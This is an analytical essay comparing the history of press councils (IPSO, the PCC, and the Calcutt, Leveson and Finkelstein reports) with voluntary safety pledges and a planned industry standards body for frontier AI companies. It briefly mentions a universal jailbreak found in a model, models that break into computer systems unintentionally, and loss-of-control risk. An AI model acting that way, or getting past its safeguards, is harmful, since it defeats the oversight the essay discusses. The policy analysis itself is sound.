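# What the record of press councils predicts about voluntary governance of frontier AI companies

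## Press councils and the promises of frontier AI companies

A press council is a body that hears complaints against newspapers and other news publishers under a code of ethics. Publishers usually set up and fund the council, and in most countries they can decline to join. Sweden has had one since 1916 and Britain since 1953. Many now call themselves media councils because they also deal with broadcasters and websites. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have signed a series of voluntary safety commitments since 2023, and three of them are planning a standards body of their own. The question in both industries is whether anyone can hold companies to rules that the companies wrote themselves.

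Britain has gone through several industry-run press bodies in seventy years, and there is a record of who sat on them, what they ruled, how they punished and which publishers stayed out. The AI record is a little over three years long and consists mostly of promises. No published study seems to have used the history of press councils to judge those promises, so each conclusion about AI drawn from newspapers is an inference and needs its own argument. The comparison is worth trying because the AI companies now propose arrangements with parts familiar from press councils: a set of standards, a body to apply them, money from the members, and voluntary membership.

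### One complaint, from front page to correction

On 9 March 2016, three months before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, *The Sun* ran the front-page headline "Queen backs Brexit". The story cited unnamed sources who said the Queen had criticised the EU in private some years earlier. By convention, the British monarch takes no side in politics. Buckingham Palace complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the press council to which *The Sun* belongs.

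A complaint to IPSO has to show a possible breach of the Editors' Code of Practice, a short document that a committee made up mostly of editors writes and revises. The Palace relied on the first clause, on accuracy, which requires papers to take care not to publish misleading information, including headlines that go beyond the article. IPSO's staff first check that the complaint concerns a member publication and falls under the code. The publisher then normally has up to 28 days to settle the matter directly, for example with a correction, an apology or a change to the online version, and many complaints go no further. If the two sides cannot agree, IPSO investigates by putting the complaint to the paper and taking evidence and arguments from both. *The Sun* maintained that its sources were good and that the article supported the headline.

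The file then goes to a Complaints Committee, made up mostly of lay members, who do not work in the news industry. The committee issues a formal ruling, called an adjudication, on whether the paper broke the code. In May 2016 it upheld the Palace's complaint. It based its ruling on the gap between the headline and the text, not on whatever the Queen had said in private. In the committee's view, the headline stated as fact that she had taken a side in the referendum, and remarks from years before could not support that.

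IPSO required *The Sun* to print the adjudication on page two, with a pointer to it on the front page, and the paper did so. It paid no fine or compensation, because a complaint of this kind cannot lead to either. Its editor, Tony Gallagher, said publicly that he stood by the headline. IPSO can fine a publisher only after a standards investigation, which examines serious or systemic failings at the publisher rather than ruling on one complaint.

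### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statute

*The Sun* had to print the ruling because its publisher had agreed, in a contract with IPSO, to publish adjudications where IPSO directed. No statute required it to. Under this kind of self-regulation, an industry writes the rules, applies them and funds the system, and no law obliges a company to take part. But once a publisher joins IPSO, it takes on obligations that it could in principle have to answer for in court, so "voluntary" describes joining better than it describes membership.

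Under co-regulation, the industry still runs the system, but the law requires it, rewards companies for joining it, or puts a public authority over it. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under statutory regulation, the legislature sets the rules or gives a public regulator the power to set them, and companies cannot opt out. In Britain, for example, a television channel needs a licence from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can fine the channel or take the licence away. Bill Gates wants something similar for AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the Microsoft co-founder wrote to the US Congress in December 2026 to ask for a standalone AI regulator.

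All three arrangements are open to capture, in which the regulated come to control the regulator's decisions. Capture of a public agency develops over time, but an industry has influence over a self-regulator from the start because it founded and funds the body. The practical question is therefore how independent of its members the self-regulator can be.

Britain has tried several answers to that question. The bodies, in order, are these:

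| Body | Years | What it was or is |
|---|---|---|
| General Council of the Press | 1953 to the early 1960s | The industry founded it after a Royal Commission recommended one; it had no lay members |
| Press Council | Early 1960s to 1990 | The same body, which the industry rebuilt with an outside chairman and some lay members after a second Royal Commission criticised it in 1962 |
| Press Complaints Commission (PCC) | 1991 to 2014 | It ruled on complaints under a written code and lost its credibility in the phone-hacking scandal |
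| Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) | Since 2014 | The industry's successor to the PCC, with most national newspapers as members |
| Impress | Recognised in 2016 | A rival regulator, mostly for small, local and online publishers |
| Press Recognition Panel | Since 2014 | It hears no complaints; it certifies the regulators |

In 2011, after it emerged how widely journalists at the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, had been listening to other people's voicemail, the government appointed a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to hold a public inquiry into the press. His report, published in November 2012, proposed that the industry should continue to regulate itself but that an outside body should check whether its regulator was any good. As a result, a royal charter set up the Press Recognition Panel to grant or refuse recognition, which is official certification that a self-regulatory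 body meets set standards of independence and effectiveness. Impress, which regulates mainly small publishers, applied and was recognised. IPSO, to which most of Britain's national press belongs, has never applied, so no outside body has certified it.

### What the AI companies have promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed on eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They would share what they learned about risks with governments and with one another, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images,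 publish what their models could and could not do, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. More companies signed over the following year. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulation covering much the same matters came into force.

Sixteen companies made stronger promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Each framework was to name thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The membership was unusually wide and included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

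Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then already published frameworks, and others followed. The frameworks use different terms, but most tie safeguards to what a model can do. A company picks a capability that would worry it, such as giving a person with little training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests for it as a model develops. If the model has the capability or comes close, the company has committed to putting certain safeguards in place before it goes on, such as stronger protection against theft or filters on the model's answers. The company chooses the capability, designs or commissions the test, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the framework. This is like a newspaper editor ruling on complaints against the paper. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, though. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence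 Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. This is a form of co-regulation, although the law leaves much of the content to the company.

The most important of the newer promises is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The six, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list them, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The text has four points, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives their wording:

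1. Each company will put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The controls are to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without anyone having meant them to.
2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes whatever they turn up.
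3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee all this and receive the reports.

The Joint Commitment borrows from corporate finance, where a company has its own controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. It borrows less from press councils, which apply one code to every member. Under the Joint Commitment, each company sets its own controls and the auditor checks whether they are "operating as intended", a test that weak controls could pass.

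It is also unclear what happens to a company that falls short. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Rugaber and colleagues quote the signatories as saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

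The accord set no dates. Those came in December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The timetable has no date by which an auditor must finish any work. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that the repercussions of missing them, if any, are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which seems more accurate. The dates are still an improvement, because on 1 January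 anyone can ask each of six companies who its auditor is.

Coverage, the share of an industry that has accepted a body's authority or signed up to its rules, depends on how it is measured. By number of companies, it has shrunk since Seoul from sixteen to six. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 promises, are not among the six. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models, all signed. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems, these six signatures may cover more of it than a longer list without those three would. The Chinese developers, whose best models are some months behind, have not signed.

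The newest and loosest text is the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that convenes discussions on international affairs. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles had gathered AI leaders in September. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. They describe AI as an engine of human progress and call for prudence at the frontier. AI must serve human beings and the environment, power must carry responsibility, and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". All of this applies to the physical world as well as the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared, and it should widen the opportunities for fulfilling work and for education. Each heading is followed by practical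 implications, for example that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI has a part in the gravest decisions about their health or liberty.

It is unclear who has promised what in the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, describes people from those companies and from Amazon as participants who contributed to them. In the same announcement, OpenAI's George Osborne welcomes the principles. Both are weaker commitments than signing. The foundation also states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Nobody is responsible for checking whether a company follows the ten principles, so their force will depend on journalists and campaigners quoting them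 back at the companies.

Compared with the system that handled the complaint against *The Sun*, these commitments set out plenty of standards but provide little independent judgment of whether companies meet them. None of them establishes a standing body, separate from the companies, that hears outsiders' complaints and issues rulings the companies have agreed in advance to accept. The closest thing to such a body is so far only a plan.

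### The Standards Authority

The plan began with Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who published a proposal on 14 July 2026 for an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA. As Constantin (2026) describes it in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the laboratories would fund the body, which would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and government agencies and the US national laboratories would help design the tests. Hassabis said the funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because testing at this level takes scarce experts and a great deal of computing power (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI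 standards body*, 2026). The federal government would oversee the body, which made this a proposal for co-regulation.

Within days, news emerged that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The government had not yet decided how to fund the regulator or what the regulator would test.

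Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's proposal, and the companies had their own reasons to like it. In June the government had put export controls on Anthropic that led the company to disable its two best models for a time, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the demands excessive. A standing body with known tests would at least be predictable. These reasons don't make the proposal insincere, but they do mean that in July the companies were comparing a supervised self-regulator with improvised orders from Washington, not with being left alone.

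The administration circulated a draft executive order that called for a supervised self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. The order then stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, because it failed to win enough support within the administration.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies' talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez objected to who writes the rules and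 who gets to take part, not to having rules, and this is also the oldest complaint about press councils. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, noted that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea of a standards body.

News came on 24 September that the three companies were "pushing forward" without government oversight, in the words of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch the body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to later reports summarised in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known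 people as chief executive, but had not set out what the body could do to a member that ignored it.

All of this comes from anonymous sources and second-hand summaries, and the details may well change before the Standards Authority opens. Still, the main change from Hassabis's model is clear enough. His model was FINRA, which gets its authority from the SEC, whereas the Standards Authority would have no public supervisor and no law would oblige anyone to join. It would be funded like FINRA and do similar technical work, but its legal position would be that of a press council. Each member would be bound only by whatever contract it had chosen to sign, and could freely leave or refuse to cooperate unless that contract penalized this.

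The Standards Authority would differ from a press council in some respects. IPSO waits until a newspaper has published something and a reader has objected. The authority would do much of its work before release, on models the public has not seen, and the reports of its functions do not mention complaints from outsiders. It would also certify auditors. The only real counterpart to that power in the British system is the Press Recognition Panel, which is independent of the publishers, whereas the companies under audit would have founded the authority.

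The Standards Authority appears not to have launched. No announcement had surfaced by 6 December 2026, though the companies' own target is early 2027. Under the Joint Commitment, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire their external auditors by 31 December. Unless the Authority opens before then, they will have chosen auditors before any body exists to certify them.

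## The case for letting an industry regulate itself

Some people see the lack of a public supervisor as the main weakness of the planned Standards Authority, while others see it as the attraction. The case for self-regulation is older than AI, and newspapers have had the longest time to develop it. It combines two claims that are easily confused: that an industry's own regulator does a better job than a law would, and that it does a better job than nothing, which is what a deadlocked legislature provides. The second claim is much easier to support, because it is enough to find that a press council improved matters a little. Supporting the first requires a comparison with what a statute would have done, which its defenders rarely offer.

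### Free expression

The case for self-regulation over legal regulation is strongest for the press. Newspapers investigate governments, so a government that can license, fine or close them has power over the people who are supposed to expose it. Even if the government censors nothing, an editor who expects trouble over a licence may drop a story about a minister.

Daphne Koene, secretary of the Netherlands' press council, gathered the views of 144 experts and stakeholders in 18 European countries in 2025. Drawing on their answers, her *Get on TRACK* puts press freedom first among the benefits of press councils. Her respondents widely agreed that self-regulation is better than government regulation. They could imagine a limited role for the state, but only in well-functioning democracies and with no say over substance.

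IPSO also objects to indirect pressure. Section 40 of Britain's Crime and Courts Act 2013 could have made publishers outside a recognised regulator pay the legal costs of people who sued them, even when the publisher won. Ministers never brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. In IPSO's *Annual Report 2024*, the chairman, Lord Faulks, welcomed the repeal because the state could no longer push publishers into a regulator it backed.

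One reply is that British television news has a statutory regulator, Ofcom, and still embarrasses governments. In December 2021 ITV News broadcast a video of Downing Street staff joking about a party during Covid restrictions. But Ofcom also requires broadcasters to be impartial, a rule few national newspapers could accept, so television also shows how far a statute can control content. The free-expression argument seems strong against licensing newspapers, but it is weaker against a law that only checks whether the industry's own regulator is independent.

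Part of the argument applies to AI. A chatbot's answers look much like speech, and the First Amendment forbids "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before expressing something. As Politico pointed out, a rule that models need approval before release might therefore be unconstitutional. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), an essay from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, compares such a rule to the review of books by former national security officials, which has led to years of disputes over delay and legitimate speech. However, many of the concerns about frontier models have little to do with expression. A law could require a company to guard its model weights against theft, or to report that a model broke into someone's computer, without preventing anyone from speaking.

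### Knowledge of the trade

Editors decide every week whether a headline claims more than its story supports or whether a reporter may approach a bereaved family. An official or a judge would have to learn to make these decisions. Koene's respondents also thought that writing a code forces journalists to agree on what good journalism is.

The gap in knowledge is probably wider in AI. Advocates of private governance reason that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the laboratories that build them, according to a critique from the Institute for Law & AI, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, gives examples of companies using that knowledge in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, it consulted more than thirty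 outside experts, and their advice shaped the release. Microsoft's reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis also argues that the European Union's AI Act largely copied arrangements companies had already built.

Yet one of his examples suggests the opposite. The British government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. A state can hire people who understand these systems, though they need the companies to give them access. Experts also do not need the deciding vote. IPSO's Complaints Committee has a lay majority, so the press itself accepts that a regulator can consult people who know the trade.

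*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that if developers with full access to their models cannot predict how the models will fail, a government programme can hardly certify them as safe. This is a fair warning about certificates, but it weakens the developers' own assurances at least as much.

### Speed

A reader who complains to IPSO pays nothing and needs no lawyer. In 2024 IPSO finished more than three quarters of its investigations within six months. The complaint about "Queen backs Brexit" took about two months, so the ruling came out before the referendum. Press councils can also consider stories that are unfair but break no law. They can extend their work to new kinds of publishing without waiting for a legislature. IPSO first ruled on online readers' comments in 2017 and on a YouTube video in 2021.

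These advantages are real, but the service has limits. Almost all of Koene's respondents said one of the biggest problems was how little the public knows about press councils. In the Netherlands, complainants must now agree not to take the same case to both the council and the courts.

For AI, the argument is that a law would be out of date by the time it took effect. The Center for Data Innovation notes that companies often develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. But the comparison applies only if a law requires officials to approve each product. California's act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, but it doesn't require official approval of each product. Companies can revise their safety frameworks as often as they like without new legislation.

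A company that can change its rules quickly can also weaken them quickly. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Joint Commitment leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A press council is less exposed to this problem because one publisher cannot rewrite a code that applies to all of them.

President Trump wrote that regulation could "drive [AI companies] into oblivion and bankruptcy", and claimed that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI (Schwartz, 2026, *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*). But a safety test that takes a month would delay a model by a month whether Congress or a private body asked for it. Apart from differences in paperwork and lawsuits, the argument from competition therefore favours self-regulation only to the extent that companies have to do less under it.

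### Political misuse

An AI regulator could become a weapon for whoever controls it. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. By his account, the proposed cabinet agency, the office that could block releases and the version of FINRA under the Treasury would all answer to an official whom the president can fire at will. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which Gadinis took as a warning about what such an agency would become.

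In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) criticizes the export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two best models in June. An executive order had just set up a supposedly voluntary evaluation process, yet when Anthropic widened access to the models, the controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. The government had published no standard for what made a model dangerous, and it relied on verbal evidence. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that produces expressive content.

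All this happened without an AI agency or a federal AI statute. The president could already use export controls, and the absence of a law on frontier models did not protect Anthropic from them. Londoño draws this conclusion himself and asks Congress for a statutory regime with clear limits on the regulator. He dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's way of approving products, but the agency at least has to give technical reasons and allow due process. His essay therefore makes a good case against government discretion without rules, but a much weaker one for letting the industry regulate itself.

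A private body would not necessarily keep the president out either. When Trump announced the Joint Commitment, Rugaber and colleagues reported, he suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee it. Some conservatives also distrust private regulators for the same reason they distrust agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier article in the same outlet that attacked bodies like FINRA as opaque and unaccountable, and as holding powers that belong in government. A private body could usefully publish its tests, because a government that then demanded something else would at least have to explain why.

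### Two designs for private standards

Gadinis concedes that nobody independent checks whether frontier AI companies follow their own procedures, and he points to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was meant to restrain the chief executive and collapsed when it tried. He proposes a written standard for these companies and a corps of auditors to verify that each one has met it.

His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards, and he describes it as a club for its first quarter-century. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to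 veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

The design is attractive and the precedent is good, but the precedent is not quite self-regulation. The club became independent because a public regulator threatened to ignore it, and its standards bind companies because governments adopted them. The auditors, the other half of the plan, have a worse history. American accountants largely policed their own audits until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress created a board to inspect them the following year.

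Cato's other proposal comes from Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. Frazier sees the appeal of a FINRA for AI, with experts in the lead and a federal agency in reserve, but doubts that this arrangement would last. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the exchanges to lead, with the government ready to intervene. By 1975 Congress had greatly expanded the SEC's authority over their rules and discipline. Frazier thinks an AI body that could keep a model off the market would also come under tighter federal control, partly because the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give private parties. Tight supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

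He would have Congress charter several private bodies, each specialising in one danger and answering to an agency that already knows the field. The body for cybersecurity might report to the government's cybersecurity agency, and the one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for testing them. The private bodies would do research, write standards, test and audit. An agency would make any decision to force disclosure, punish a company or block a model, or would promptly review it before it took effect.

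Frazier admits that companies might shop around for the easiest evaluator, so he wants the common minimum. Another difficulty is that no established agency comparable to the health department handles loss of control, which he lists among the real risks, and a single general-purpose model might have to satisfy all the bodies at once. The design also depends on Congress at every stage.

### Better than law, or better than nothing

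Very few people in AI seem to think self-regulation is better than law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal governance in June 2026. OpenAI subtitled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) "A blueprint for a federal framework". The three companies turned to a body of their own afterwards. Even Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight, accepts in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that only government can supply democratic legitimacy. Trump, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta come closest to arguing that self-regulation is better. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility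 for its own products.

Most other supporters of self-regulation accept it as a fallback because Congress has not acted. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a legal article, presents it as a primary mechanism of American AI governance in the near term. The article identifies antitrust law as the main constraint, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A voluntary body may therefore need legal permission to arrange such agreements, which would be its most important work.

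An industry that doesn't regulate itself is also usually subject to some government oversight. California has its act, and Washington has shown that it will use export controls. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that make deceptive claims about their AI. An AI standards body has to add something to these, and it could leave the public worse off if legislators took it as a reason not to act.

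The evidence from newspapers mostly supports the weaker claim too. An independent review in 2023 found that IPSO had "influenced the industry for the better", and by IPSO's own count, 71 per cent of the complaints within its remit over three years ended well for the complainant. Neither finding compares IPSO with a statutory regulator. Koene, who runs the office of a press council, says that hers is not a scientific study. Her respondents' agreement is good evidence of why people in the field value press councils, but it cannot settle whether a law would work better.

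### What the position has to show

The case for self-regulation of frontier AI depends on having a regulator that is independent even though nobody forces its members to accept its independence. A regulator shows that independence by ruling against the companies that fund it. IPSO did this, for example, when it upheld a complaint of sex discrimination over a column in *The Sun* about the Duchess of Sussex. Its staff acknowledge that publishers sometimes attack its decisions in print, and ask only that they comply.

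The body must also find serious faults, including those that no outsider can see. Readers could compare the headline about the Queen with the article beneath it, but they could not know that reporters were listening to voicemail. AI is closer to the voicemail case. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She was arguing against barriers to release because they would keep outside experts away from the models for longer, but her point also applies to a voluntary body that sees only what its members choose to submit.

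Finally, companies must comply even when it hurts their business. An AI company that holds back a model can lose its lead, while a newspaper that prints a ruling on page two loses some space and some pride. Some evidence suggests that AI companies will hold back models. Gadinis notes that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and confined it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. But Anthropic made that judgment itself. A standards body would have to get a company to restrict a model the company thought was safe, while a competitor was preparing to release one.

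## The case that self-regulation fails without law

Critics of self-regulation doubt that any voluntary body could make a company hold back a model in those circumstances. Inquiries into the press and recent attacks on AI companies' promises rely on much the same argument:

1. A company keeps a rule that hurts its business only if breaking the rule would cost it more.
2. A voluntary body cannot impose that cost on a member that does not want to pay.
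3. Serious restraint therefore needs law.

The second premise depends on members being free to leave. Suppose that belonging to a standards body is worth $50 million a year to an AI company, in reputation and in trouble avoided. The company would probably pay a $10 million fine to remain a member, but if the body told it to delay a model at a cost of $500 million, it would do better to resign. The value of membership therefore limits what the body can demand. A contract can bind members for some years, as IPSO's does, but they have to agree to it first. If this is right, a voluntary body could handle small matters well for decades and still fail at a large one.

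### Calcutt's two reports

A government committee on press intrusion, chaired by the barrister Sir David Calcutt, reported in 1990. The committee would have preferred self-regulation if it worked, but it had lost confidence in the Press Council. Newspapers had ridiculed the council's rulings, the industry had kept it short of money, and it was trying to defend press freedom while judging the press. The committee proposed giving the industry one last chance under a new Press Complaints Commission. Hansard (1990) records the warning that a publicly funded statutory tribunal would take over if enforcement broke down generally.

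Ministers asked Calcutt to review the system again after 18 months. In *Review of Press Self-Regulation*, Calcutt (1993) concluded that the PCC was not an effective regulator, because the industry had set it up, paid for it, dominated it and written a code that favoured the press. But newspapers generally printed its rulings, and he found neither defiance nor a serious breakdown of the system.

The 1990 report had described the new body in detail, but publishers adopted only the easier parts, such as a smaller membership, a code and quicker handling of complaints. They did not accept independent appointments, a code written by the commission itself, or inquiries that the commission could start without a complaint. Calcutt based his case on these omissions, inferring that the industry was unwilling to go further. In his lecture *Freedom of the Press*, Calcutt (1994) asked whether the press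 would accept regulation only while it was ineffective. If so, good compliance is weak evidence that a regulator works, since members will obey a body that requires little of them.

One episode in Calcutt's review shows how a press regulator can depend on the editors it oversees. In July 1992 *The People* exposed an affair involving David Mellor, the minister who had warned the press that it was drinking in the "last-chance saloon". The PCC called an emergency meeting. On her way in, Patsy Chapman, who edited the *News of the World* and sat on the commission, publicly threatened to resign if it found that the story was not in the public interest. The commission then announced that it had made no ruling because nobody involved had complained. Calcutt did not claim that her threat decided the matter, but a regulator that needs editors to take part has to take such threats seriously.

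Calcutt also had evidence for the first premise. Many of the most notorious stories had raised circulation significantly, and readers who told pollsters they hated intrusion did not necessarily stop buying the papers. The paper that got the scoop kept the profit, while the damage to the industry's reputation was shared by all. Calcutt summarised a Lords debate in which Lord Wyatt said that editors had laughed at the PCC's condemnation of stories about the Prince and Princess of Wales, and had carried on because they knew their rivals would.

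Calcutt proposed a tribunal that could fine newspapers, compensate victims, open its own investigations and stop the publication of material that broke its code. The power to stop publication is very hard to reconcile with a free press, even though he wanted the tribunal to be independent of ministers. Others also disputed his diagnosis. Downey's *When restraint can turn into censorship* compared it with another review, which had found "unequivocal evidence" that self-regulation was working. The government agreed with Calcutt that the PCC was ineffective but never created the tribunal.

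### Leveson and Finkelstein

Some witnesses told the Leveson Inquiry that this history showed a misplaced faith in the industry's ability to regulate itself. Lord Justice Leveson concluded in 2012 that the Press Complaints Commission had never been a regulator. It handled complaints but lacked the powers to investigate a publisher, and it had relied heavily on what the newspaper told it about phone hacking. The industry offered him a stronger body based on contracts. He described this plan as the industry "marking its own homework" and rejected it because it left editors too much influence.

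As Britain's deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg supported legislation to carry out Leveson's main recommendation. He later spent several years as a senior executive at Meta. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he applied the phrase "marking their own homework" to AI companies in September 2026.

Leveson does not fully support the third step of the argument, since his scheme left publishers free to stay out. Ray Finkelstein, a former federal judge who reported to the Australian government in the same year, went further and recommended a government-funded News Media Council with authority over publishers whether they agreed or not. The Australian Press Council depended on publishers for its money, and they could leave or cut their contributions. Finkelstein thought it had neither the funds nor the powers to hold them to account.

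The penalties Finkelstein proposed were mild. His council could not fine anyone, but it could order a correction, an apology or a right of reply, and a court could enforce the order. An editor who defied the court would be in contempt, which opponents pointed out could mean prison. Finkelstein mainly wanted the law to keep publishers from leaving the council. Australia never set it up.

The campaign group Hacked Off makes a similar case against IPSO today. In an article that the media law blog Inforrm republished, it counts 53 upheld complaints out of more than 6,500 in 2025. That ratio proves little by itself, because a good regulator would also reject complaints that fell outside its code. The more damaging fact is that IPSO has never opened a standards investigation or fined a member since it began work in 2014. Perhaps no publisher has done anything bad enough to warrant either. Hacked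 Off thinks some clearly have, but an outsider cannot tell without the kind of investigation that IPSO has not held.

### Gaps in voluntary AI oversight

When seven AI companies made their promises to the White House in 2023, *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) called an agreement without penalties or a watchdog a handshake. In September, Bill Gates similarly said that AI needed safeguards beyond self-regulation and called on Congress to pass a law (Reuters, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026).

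The fullest official version of the argument is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which a cross-party group of British MPs published in November. It starts with the government's AI Security Institute, whose work the committee admires. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But the institute has no legal right to see a model. The MPs say voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The last gap is the most serious, because a company needs to be compelled only when it disagrees with the institute.

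The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

- Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- The state has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
- Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies are insufficient.
- Companies need not produce evidence of safety before release.
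- They need not report incidents.
- The government lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment.
- Safeguards are too weak for releases that a company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
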